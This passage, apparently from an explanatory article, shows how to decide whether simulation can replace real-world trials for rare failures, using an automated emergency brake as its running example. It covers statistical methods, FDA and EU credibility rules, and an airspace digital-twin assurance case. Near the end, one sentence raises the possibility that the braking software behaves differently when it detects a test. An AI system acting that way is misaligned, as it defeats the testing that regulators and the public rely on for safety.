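A second version of the rule needs no threshold. It sorts the runs by how close the fast simulator's margin is to zero, then replaces their results with the slow simulator's in batches, starting with the closest, until the estimate stops changing. Li and Xiu tried batches of 100 on a problem with a failure probability of about 0.0036. With an accurate fast simulator, 300 slow runs gave the same answer as a million. With a less accurate one, the procedure stopped after 1,000 slow runs with an error of 0.0025, about 70% of the true value. It stopped because one batch happened to leave the estimate unchanged, which is poor evidence that later batches would do the same.

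In *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) fit extra surrogates just for the region near zero, so that fewer of the runs there need the slow simulator. Their method still relies on the first surrogate to locate that region.

A less accurate simulator that takes less compute can also speed up the search for failures in a more accurate one. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) train an agent to cause the most likely collision by controlling a pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. The agent first finds a collision in the less accurate simulator. They then use the backward algorithm, which starts the accurate simulator 10 steps before the end of that collision and trains the agent to cause a collision from there. Whenever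 the agent succeeds, they move the start 4 steps earlier, until it can cause a collision from the beginning. If they move the start back five times in a row without finding a collision, they reject the original collision as a product of the less accurate simulator.

In one test, the low-fidelity simulator rounded every quantity to one decimal place. After 57,200 steps in it, the agent needed 2,840 steps in the accurate simulator to find a collision, compared with 46,800 when it started from scratch. When the low-fidelity simulator instead used time steps five times as long, the agent needed 15,230 accurate steps, compared with 44,800 from scratch. The method doesn't give a failure rate, and it doesn't speed up the search for a collision that the low-fidelity simulator cannot produce.

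*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo, 2024) combined the search for failures with an estimate of their rate. It used 44,911 recorded segments of driving, each with 32 simulated continuations. A segment counted as a near-accident if the time to collision became very short in at least about a quarter of its continuations, with the cutoff set so that 1% of segments qualified. A faster version of the test used only 5 continuations. A Gaussian process predicted the result for every segment, and the method repeatedly chose the segment and test version that would reduce uncertainty most per unit of computation.

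After using as much computation as 50 full tests, the study used the predictions to choose about 2,200 segments for importance sampling. These included 51% of all near-accidents, compared with 5% for random sampling. The estimated rate had a relative variance of 0.0085, compared with a reported 0.135 for random sampling, which is about 16 times as much. That random baseline apparently gave segments random, unequal probabilities, which adds variance. By the standard formula, drawing 2,200 segments with equal probability gives about 0.044, so the improvement over plain random sampling is probably closer to fivefold.

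The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the Gaussian process is wrong, because its predictions only determine which segments to test. But the 32 continuations are also simulated, so the result estimates the rate of near-accidents in the simulator, not on the road.

### Correcting the simulator with paired real trials

To correct a simulator toward reality, engineers can run n real trials and simulate each of them under the same conditions. They then run the simulator alone on many more conditions drawn from the same distribution. Let Y be a real result and F the simulated result for the same conditions. The method of control variates estimates the real average as

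average Y in the pairs − λ × (average F in the pairs − average F in all simulated runs).

If the real trials happened to fall on easy conditions, the simulated results for those conditions should also be unusually good, and the formula uses this to correct for the luck. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the simulator is badly biased, because the bias appears in both averages of F and cancels.

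The gain depends on r, the correlation between Y and F. With the best choice of λ and enough extra simulated runs, the variance is (1 − r²) times the variance from the real trials alone. That leaves 75% of the variance when r is 0.5 and 19% when r is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 paired trials are therefore as informative as about 526 unpaired ones.

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed for combining a few reliable labels with many machine predictions, uses the simple choice λ = 1. With N extra simulated runs, its basic form is

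estimate = (1/N) × Σ F (extra runs) + (1/n) × Σ (Y − F) (pairs).

The first term is the simulator's average and the second is the average correction. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of its real trials, and the simulator predicts 70% for those trials and 66% over 10,000 extra runs. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 66 − 10 = 56%. With control variates and λ = 0.5, the estimate would be 60 − 0.5 × 4 = 58%. Prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the real trials alone only if Y − F varies less than Y. When Y and F vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

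Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. To raise the correlation between simulated and real scores, they used the same random seed for both and averaged the simulated score over slightly shifted starting positions.

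For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would take to get an equally narrow interval from real trials alone. For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. The formula 1 − r² would give a saving of about half for the first policy. Part of the difference is that intervals valid for small samples are wider than those valid only in the limit of very many trials.

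That validity requires the paired and extra conditions to come from the same distribution. In this experiment, the researchers took the extra objects from online collections of models and removed types unlike their real objects. If the remaining models still included harder shapes than those in the toy kitchen, the corrected average would be too low for the toys, and the confidence interval would not reflect the mismatch.

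*Sim2Val* (2025) applies control variates to automated driving and four-legged robots, and adds a function that strengthens the correlation when the raw simulated metric predicts the real one poorly. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference for fine manipulation, with simulated scenes built from images by 3D Gaussian splatting. It computes separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average, and gives the correction about nine-tenths of the permitted error probability because the correction estimate rests on far fewer trials.

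The two approaches differ in how far engineers can trust their intervals. Badithela and colleagues warn that an existing control-variate method can underestimate its variance when there are few paired trials, because it estimates the variance from those trials. They tested the method with a second simulator in place of reality, which let them compute the true average closely. The share of intervals that contained the true average could fall as they added simulated runs, even when the two simulators' results had a correlation of about 0.97. An authority with a few hundred stops should therefore use an interval that is valid for small samples, even if it is wider.

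Hemo and colleagues use control variates to train policies, and their analysis shows that a simulator can reduce only the variance caused by some conditions being harder than others. It can't reduce the variance due to chance within the same conditions, because simulated chance events are independent of the real ones. For example, if a brake's software freezes at random, simulating the same stop doesn't reveal whether the real brake will freeze.

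### When no paired trial fails

For a safety decision, Y is 1 if the real stop ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and F is the same for the simulated stop. The relevant correlation is between Y and F, and it can be far lower than the correlation between the real and simulated margins.

For the simulator that ignores ice but is otherwise perfect, the correlation between real and simulated margins is 0.995, so control variates would remove 99% of the variance from an estimate of the average margin. They would remove only 13% from an estimate of the collision rate, because the correlation between real and simulated collision indicators is only 0.36. Most real collisions happen on ice in cases where the simulator predicts a safe stop.

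The experiment by Badithela and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. The correlation of 0.59 for the general policy came from trials at four starting positions, one of which was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality. Without the hard position, the robot succeeded more consistently and the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator's results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict which objects would cause trouble at the easy ones, and none of the combined methods beat real trials alone. A good brake is closer to the case without the hard position, because it succeeds almost everywhere.

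When failures are rare, engineers can't even measure the correlation. If the brake fails in 1 of 10,000 stops, there is a 97% chance that 300 paired trials will contain no real collision. Every Y is then 0, so its correlation with F is undefined. If the simulator also predicts 300 safe stops, every correction Y − F is 0, and prediction-powered inference returns the simulator's failure probability with no apparent sampling error. An engineer could easily mistake this for a successful validation.

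The 300 agreements do establish something. Every real collision is either one that the simulator predicts or one that it misses, so

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability of a missed collision.

By the rule of three, 300 pairs without a missed collision give an upper bound of 1% on the last term. To approve the brake, the authority needs that bound to be below 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, the gap between the simulated failure probability and the limit. That would take about 44,000 paired stops, more than the 30,000 stops the authority would need without a simulator.

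The authority could use its real stops more efficiently by staging them where the simulator predicts a margin close to zero, as in the hybrid rule. A hundred such stops would give a good estimate of how often the brake fails in the 0.3% of conditions that the simulator predicts to be dangerous. But they would leave the other 99.7% untested, and showing by random trials that the failure probability there is below 1 in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 stops. To use fewer, engineers have to assume some relationship between the conditions they tested and those they didn't.

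### Curves of simulator error across scenarios

Engineers can measure how the simulator's error varies across scenarios. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) gives a method that assumes nothing about how the simulator works. For the brake, a scenario could be a combination of road surface, speed and obstacle, with several real stops in each. For each scenario, engineers calculate a confidence set for the true real-world result, such as the average margin, and find the largest discrepancy between the simulated result and any value in that set. They then sort these worst-case discrepancies into a curve, whose value at the 95% level is an error that about 95% of scenarios should not exceed.

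The method assumes that the tested scenarios are independent draws from the same population as future scenarios. It generally needs more than one real trial per scenario, because a single braking test in each can't distinguish a brake that fails half the time in every scenario from one that always fails in half the scenarios and works in the rest.

With m scenarios, Lin and colleagues prove that the share of future scenarios covered by the curve may fall short of the stated level by up to

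√(ln(6/δ)/(2m)) + 1/m + (1/γ) × √(2 ln(3m/δ)/m),

where γ is the average confidence level of the sets and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. After a small adjustment for γ, the guarantee holds at every level of the curve at once.

With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 scenarios, the shortfall can be as much as 21 percentage points. With a million scenarios it can still be 0.8 points, or about 80 times the authority's limit. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, and the curve is useful for comparing simulators or finding that one scenario in ten has a large error. Lin and colleagues used it to compare four language models that simulate people's answers to survey questions, where errors of that frequency matter. But the guarantee cannot rule out large errors in 1 scenario in 10,000, and all the collisions could occur in those scenarios.

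### Bounds from the shape of the failure region

Stronger assumptions about the margin can give much stronger results. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews methods that produce a guaranteed upper bound on a failure probability. One assumes monotonicity, meaning that a harsher condition never improves the margin.

Suppose the margin depends only on speed and grip, and never grows when the car goes faster or the road gets slicker. A single successful stop then proves that the brake works at every lower speed on every road with better grip. If only 1 in 20,000 emergency stops happens at a higher speed than the test, and only 1 in 20,000 happens on a slicker road, then at most 1 in 10,000 falls outside the conditions the test covers. This one stop would therefore show that the brake meets the authority's limit.

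Most brakes would probably fail such a harsh test, and engineers would then need many more stops to find where the failures begin. The bounds also loosen quickly as the number of conditions grows. Bousquet reports an artificial example with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. After 200 runs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was about 5% of the true value with two conditions, about 2.6 times the true value with three, and almost 9 times with four.

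Monotonicity can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a brake that switches itself off at walking pace would stop safely at 50 kilometers per hour but hit a pedestrian at 5. The list of conditions also has to be complete. If the test didn't include harsh glare, a successful stop doesn't show that the brake will work in glare.

Another method assumes a known limit, L, on how fast the margin can change. If a stop ends with 4 meters to spare, and the margin changes by at most 2 meters for each unit of change in the conditions, every stop within 2 units of the tested one is also safe. An algorithm can divide the space of conditions into cubes, test the center of each, and subdivide those that it cannot yet classify as safe or unsafe. After n tests with d conditions, for d of at least 2, the gap between the bounds is at most proportional to

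n^(−1/(d − 1)).

With two conditions, ten times as many tests make the gap ten times smaller. With six, the same reduction takes 100,000 times as many tests, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate under these assumptions alone. Bousquet knows of only one application of these results, an artificial problem with a single variable and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000.

Finding L is also difficult. Researchers can calculate it for some neural networks, but the limit for a network that models the brake is not a limit for the brake itself. A tiny change in conditions can make a wheel lock or a camera fail to detect a pedestrian, which can change the margin by many meters. A cap on the simulator's error is just as hard to establish.

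### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, so engineers can count them in real stops and extrapolate to zero margin. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tails, partly justifies this extrapolation. For most common smooth distributions, the tail beyond a high threshold approaches one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions. The simplest is the exponential curve, which falls by the same factor with every meter.

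Suppose the authority can record 10,000 real stops, a third of the number it needs for a direct test. It counts the stops with margins below 3 meters and those with margins below 2 meters, then assumes the count falls by the same factor again for each of the last 2 meters. The table shows the expected counts for the brake with and without icy stops.

| | No icy stops | 1 icy stop in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
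| Stops with a margin below 3 m | 26 | 32 |
| Stops with a margin below 2 m | 7 | 12 |
| Extrapolated failure probability | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| True failure probability | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The extrapolated figures are wrong by up to about 60%, but both fall on the correct side of the limit. The method detects the danger from ice, which the simulator missed completely, because icy stops produce near misses as well as collisions. But the counts are so small that chance alone could easily double or halve either estimate, so the authority would need more stops before relying on the result.

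Extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses. That is reasonable for a slippery road, where the car stops a little later as grip decreases, but not for a camera that overlooks a pedestrian entirely, because the car then doesn't brake at all. If this happened once in 5,000 stops, the brake's failure rate would be twice the limit, but the counts would include no additional near misses. Ten thousand stops would contain two such collisions on average, but there would be a 14% chance of seeing none. The extrapolated failure probability would then be the same as if the camera never missed anyone.

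## Deciding whether simulation makes a real-world trial unnecessary

The authority only has to know whether its brake's failure probability is above or below 1 in 10,000. Neither a simulator nor a few hundred real stops can measure that probability precisely, but a rough estimate can be enough. The authority can decide whether to rely on the simulator in four steps.

1. Name the decision, the quantity of interest and the threshold at which the decision would change.
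2. Take the simulator's estimate of that quantity, from enough runs to make sampling error small.
3. Work out how far the real value could plausibly be from the estimate.
4. Check whether any value in that range would change the decision. If none would, the authority doesn't need a real trial for this decision.

Suppose, as before, that the simulator misstates the failure probability by a factor of ten at most.

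| Simulated failure probability | Plausible range | Decision | Error that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | Approve | 1,000-fold |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻² | Reject | 50-fold |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Unsettled | 3.3-fold |

If the simulator could be wrong by a factor of ten, any estimate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ leaves the decision open. Outside that range, the authority doesn't need to know the error exactly. To approve the brake on an estimate of 10⁻⁷, it only has to be confident that the simulator isn't wrong by a factor of 1,000.

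That is still a substantial claim, because omitted conditions add to the failure probability instead of multiplying it. The icy stops in the earlier example added about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If a simulator without ice gave an estimate of 10⁻⁷, the real figure would be about 2,000 times higher. To approve the brake, the authority needs an argument that everything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong adds less than about 10⁻⁴ in total.

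The rejection at 5 × 10⁻³ could be a mistake if the simulator produces collisions that wouldn't happen in reality. For the brake to meet the limit, at least 49 of every 50 simulated collisions would have to be false. Engineers can check this by restaging 20 randomly chosen simulated collisions on a track. If at least 5 also happen there, engineers can be confident in the rejection, because the chance of that many would be below 1 in 10,000 if only 1 in 50 were real.

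The plausible range also has to be wider if the carmaker used the same simulator to choose the brake, because the estimate for the winning design is usually too favorable.

### Trials that could not change the decision

The simulator's estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is not enough to decide whether to use the brake, but a trial in real cars is justified only if its result could change the decision.

A hundred random stops without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, that the brake fails in fewer than about 3% of stops. That bound is 300 times the limit and 100 times the highest value the authority thought plausible before the trial. If the authority had considered failure probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ equally likely, 100 successful stops would lower the probability of the higher value from 50% to 49.3%.

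A collision would be much more informative, raising that probability to 99%. But even if the higher value is correct, there is only a 3% chance of seeing a collision in 100 stops. The authority would mostly waste money if it ran the trial on a closed track with a dummy, and running it on a public road would expose people to a doubtful brake while providing almost no information. A hundred successes in a row could also persuade people who don't do the arithmetic that the brake is safe.

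### Cheaper ways to resolve the doubt

The authority may do better to ask why the plausible range is so wide. Suppose the main doubt is about ice, which the simulator leaves out, and 1 stop in 1,000 is icy. If the simulated failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is right for all other stops, the brake meets the limit as long as fewer than about 6.8% of icy stops end in a collision. With a standard deviation of 2.5 meters, the margin on ice must average at least 3.7 meters.

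Engineers could estimate that mean with a standard error of half a meter by staging 25 stops on ice. If the true mean were 2 meters, as in the earlier example, their estimate would typically be more than three standard errors below 3.7 meters, and the authority could reject the brake. A hundred random stops would have less than a 10% chance of including any on ice.

A real-world trial may not need a whole car. At 30 kilometers per hour, the braking distance is 35 meters if the friction coefficient is 0.10 and 24 meters if it is 0.15. Towing an instrumented wheel across a frozen track would measure the coefficient directly. But testing one component can miss interactions, such as brake software that miscalculates the car's speed when all four wheels slip.

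Existing records might answer the question without any test. If road and weather records showed that only 1 stop in 10,000 was icy, collisions on ice would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability instead of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the brake would pass. Crash reports and warranty claims for an older car with the same brake hardware could also help.

Engineers could improve the simulator instead, although adding ice to it only helps if they have evidence for how slippery the ice should be. They could also ask someone who has spent several winters testing brakes, who might mention that the radar ices over. The engineers couldn't get a failure probability from that remark, but they would know what to measure.

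Finally, the authority can decline to proceed or proceed only in part, for example by approving the brake on condition that it switches itself off near freezing. Waiting could allow crashes that the brake would have prevented.

### When a real experiment repays its cost

Trusting a simulator too much is also dangerous. Zhao and colleagues call hazards missed in simulation catastrophic. Some discrepancies are so large that a few real trials expose them. Policies that Muratore and colleagues trained in a single simulator succeeded in simulation but failed almost every time on the real devices.

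A short trial is good at finding errors of that size. A hundred stops have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that causes a collision in 3% of stops. The trial can't confirm that the brake meets its limit, but a collision would show that the authority's argument for a tenfold error was probably wrong. A trial for this purpose makes sense if the authority doubts the argument and can run the stops safely.

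In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) analyze when an experiment is worth running. They consider an operator, such as a retailer, who chooses actions using a simulator fitted to past data. Conditions then change in a way the operator can't observe directly. If a store sells out, its records show that customers bought everything on the shelves, but not how much more they would have bought. Updating the simulator with those records, however often, can't reveal this unmet demand.

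They define the value of an experiment as its gain minus its price. The gain is zero if conditions have settled and the same action is best under every explanation consistent with the existing data. As in the fourth step of the authority's procedure, it isn't worth paying to remove uncertainty that couldn't change the decision.

An experiment can pay if the data leave open explanations that recommend different actions, or if conditions keep changing faster than the operator can update the simulator. In the first case, suppose conditions have settled and the experiment identifies the best policy. For n stores or machines, a horizon of T periods and an experiment at time t₀, Parikh and colleagues prove that the gain is at least

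n × (T − t₀) × (advantage of the best policy per period) − n × κ,

where κ is a constant that doesn't depend on n or T. If the better policy earns $2 more per machine per day, 1,000 machines with 500 days left would gain $1 million, less the constant for each machine. An experiment on a few machines can therefore pay for itself through the machines that never take part.

They also prove a limit on what anyone can detect without trying something new. Imagine two worlds that differ only in situations the current policy never enters. The records from both worlds look the same until somebody enters one of those situations. For any method of detecting the difference,

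P(alarm if the worlds differ) − P(alarm if they don't) ≤ P(entering such a situation at least once).

The last probability is for the case where nothing has changed. Each entry for that case has a loss of at least p, because the current policy was already the best. A method with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change must therefore have an average loss of at least 0.75p in that case.

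The same reasoning applies to the brake. A hundred random stops have a 9.5% chance of including one on ice. If the simulator is wrong only about ice, no analysis of those stops can raise the chance of an alarm by more than 9.5 percentage points over the false alarm rate. Staging stops on ice removes this limit.

Parikh and colleagues tested their ideas on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock was cheap, no method beat the original policy by more than about 3%. When it was expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, updating the simulator from ordinary sales usually worked best. When mistakes were expensive and the shift was widespread, experiments usually did best. Where the shift was hardest to detect from ordinary sales, the median gain over the original policy was 72% with experiments and 51% with updating alone.

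When nothing had changed, the experiments typically lost about 2% of the fleet's value, close to what the simulator had predicted. Two methods that explored on all machines without a budget lost between 16% and 96%. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and predicting the loss, but using it to rank the possible experiments worked no better than choosing among them at random.

The "real" fleet in this study was itself a simulation, and the aim was average profit. A lost sale is also easier to accept than an injury when running an experiment to gain information. The result that applies most directly to safety decisions is that an experiment has to test the conditions in doubt, and its result has to matter for enough future decisions to justify running it.

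### What credibility standards require

Regulators have formalized parts of this procedure. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2023 guidance, which builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

A manufacturer first states a question of interest, which must be about the real world, not the model. An acceptable question is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial load the manufacturer anticipates. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then describes the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and whether physical, animal or clinical tests will also contribute.

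The next consideration is model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. The effect on a patient might range from inconvenience to death. An error is also more likely to go uncorrected if the model is the only evidence than if it supplements physical tests. The manufacturer should aim for stronger evidence when the risk is greater. In a bench test, for example, the lowest level of evidence uses a single sample, the next uses several, and the highest uses a statistically relevant number.

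Before collecting evidence, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be sufficient. Afterwards, it judges the actual evidence, including how close the predictions come to the safety threshold. Predictions far from the threshold leave more room for model error, as in the authority's case of 10⁻⁷.

Pathmanathan sets no separate requirement for rare failures. Asking about the worst case avoids the need for a failure probability only if the manufacturer has anticipated the worst case correctly. A statistically relevant number of samples could also be far too small to include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. The guidance doesn't specify how much credibility a submission needs. It also excludes models based purely on data, which would rule out a learned world model. NASA has a separate standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009.

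The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers approval of the driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It distinguishes nominal traffic scenarios from critical ones, which include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Its examples of environmental conditions include heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras. Manufacturers have to describe how they selected nominal scenarios, critical scenarios and scenarios in which components fail. One part of the regulation covers the credibility of simulation tools used as evidence, and another covers reporting by manufacturers once the vehicles are in service.

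The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. This gives an approval authority a threshold, but testing against it is demanding because human drivers rarely have serious crashes.

### An assurance case for simulated airspace

An assurance case is a structured argument that shows how evidence supports a claim and under what assumptions. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes one under development for a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulator that draws on data from real flights. Its main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, which include training and testing AI agents for air traffic control but not controlling real aircraft.

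They divide the claim into four arguments:

- The recorded data match the real world.
- The twin's replays match the recorded data.
- The flight paths it predicts match the replays.
- The connection to the AI agents preserves that accuracy, so that researchers can assess the agents properly.

Each argument depends on the ones before it, which makes errors easier to trace. For example, the records sometimes label an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now", so a simulated aircraft would start descending too early. The fault is in the data, so improving the flight model wouldn't remove it. Keane and colleagues use radar tracks to see when the pilot actually began to descend, then correct the label.

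One part of the case concerns descending Boeing 737-800s. The twin generates many possible descents to represent unknowns such as the aircraft's weight, and the researchers compare the distribution of these descents with that of real flights. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.158, so the simulated and real shares of aircraft that have finished descending by a given time differ by up to 15.8 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is 31.8 seconds.

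Whether those differences are acceptable depends on the use, and Keane and colleagues have not set a threshold for them. For now they check whether the distributions appear similar and whether new versions of the twin improve. Nobody can complete the fourth step of the procedure without a threshold, and the researchers don't claim to have done so. They describe the case as a map of the evidence still needed and say the twin is not yet assured even for training and testing.

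Using the twin in real operations would require further evaluation. Keane and colleagues suggest searching for failure modes and replacing the mean error with value at risk, which is the error that a chosen share of predictions stays within. Controllers must normally keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The average position error could be half a mile even if 1 prediction in 10,000 was 6 miles off. A value at risk for 99% of predictions wouldn't reveal that error either, so the chosen share has to be high enough to include failures that rare.

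The assurance case also makes it easier to question what the twin covers. The twin doesn't yet support holding patterns, and its flight model is currently trained on data from July to September 2019. Someone who wanted to use it for a winter storm would know to ask for evidence that it is accurate in those conditions.

### A test of agreement on risk

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure for comparing simulated and real failure rates directly, which they call Risk Estimation Fidelity. With s and r again standing for the failure rates estimated from simulated and real tests, a simulator meets the standard for a tolerance ε and an error probability α if

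P(|s − r| < ε) > 1 − α.

The engineers start with a limited number of real tests, run the simulator and check whether it meets the condition. If it fails, they add runs to reduce sampling error. If it still fails, they improve the simulator and try again. If that doesn't work, they report the smallest tolerance it can meet. After it passes, they run it on a large scale and keep checking it against data from vehicles on the road.

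In their invented near-miss example, the road rate is 3.4%, and the simulator's rate must be within 2 percentage points of it with 95% confidence. The simulator's first 2,000 runs give 2.25%, but the probability of agreement within that tolerance is only 83%. Doubling the runs raises the probability to 91%, which is still too low. After the engineers improve the simulator, 2,000 new runs give 2.9%, and the simulator narrowly passes.

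A tolerance of 2 percentage points is reasonable for near-misses but is 200 times the authority's limit for collisions. Making it small enough for collisions would take roughly as many real stops as testing the brake directly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not work if failures are too rare to appear in the real tests. They regard a failed test as good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample is unrepresentative, but say a pass must be combined with evidence about the physical models and how the developers built them.

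They also suggest changes that would make the measure more useful for a safety decision, such as using relative instead of absolute error and penalizing missed hazards more than false alarms. A future Bayesian version could give the probability that the real system is no worse than the simulated one. This would address the authority's question more directly, but the result would depend on what the engineers believed about the simulator beforehand.

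### Whether the plausible error is only a guess

The procedure depends on the plausible range, and a carmaker could object that the authority made up the factor of ten. That objection is partly right. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025) argue in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* that judging fidelity always involves subjective choices. People can compare a model only with what they know about the real system, not with the system itself.

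They also argue that a statement about fidelity has no definite meaning until someone specifies the conditions. Their example is the approximation sin x ≈ x, with x in radians, which is accurate to within 1% for angles up to about 14 degrees but 57% too high at 90 degrees. Likewise, "accurate within a factor of ten" means little unless the authority specifies which roads, weather and brakes it applies to.

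But some guesses have much better support than others, and the simulator's record with earlier products can provide it. Suppose carmakers used the simulator for five earlier brakes, whose real failure rates are now known from years of use, and its worst understatement was fourfold. If the new brake is comparable to those five, there is a 1 in 6 chance that the simulator understates its failure rate by more than it did for any of them. To reduce that chance to 5%, the authority would need records for 19 earlier brakes.

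Engineers can also list what the simulator leaves out and assume the worst about each item. Suppose it omits blinding sun, which affects 1 stop in 50,000, a flooded road (1 in 100,000) and a frozen radar (1 in 200,000). Even if every such stop ended in a collision, these conditions would add only 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability. With a simulated failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the brake would still pass if the simulator understated the risk in all other stops by less than a factor of 2.2.

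The weak point is that the list may be incomplete, which investigations of real crashes can test. If 40 randomly chosen collisions involving similar brakes all had causes that the simulator or the list covers, then with 95% confidence, other causes account for fewer than about 7% of such collisions. This evidence helps only if the new brake fails for similar reasons. A new camera, for example, could cause failures that none of the older cars had.

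The authority should settle on the range before it sees the simulator's estimate. Otherwise, a carmaker with an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ will be tempted to argue for a threefold error because that is just small enough for approval. Planning the evidence in advance, as the FDA recommends, offers similar protection.

The authority should also state the assumptions alongside the result. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* a method for putting an upper bound on a failure probability with, for example, 99.9% confidence. It says the bound still depends on the simulator or test setup reflecting the real system well enough and on using the right distribution of operating conditions. Stating those assumptions lets other people challenge them, which they can't do if they are told only that the engineers tested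 a lot.

Sometimes engineers can't settle by argument whether a real-world trial is needed. Suppose one team makes a reasonable case for a threefold error and another for a thirtyfold error. With an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the first team's highest plausible value is 9 × 10⁻⁵ and the second's is 9 × 10⁻⁴, so the decision depends on which team is right. If neither can show that the other is wrong, the authority should leave the judgment open and say what evidence would resolve it. It should do the same if nobody can confidently list the important omissions, or if the braking software may behave differently when it detects a test.

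The authority still has to decide whether to allow the brake in the meantime, which depends on what happens when it fails. If a failure only means that drivers must stop the car themselves, as they do now, a monitored release in a few thousand cars may add little risk and would start to provide the missing data. If the brake can also stop a car suddenly on an empty highway, the authority has a much stronger reason not to allow it yet.
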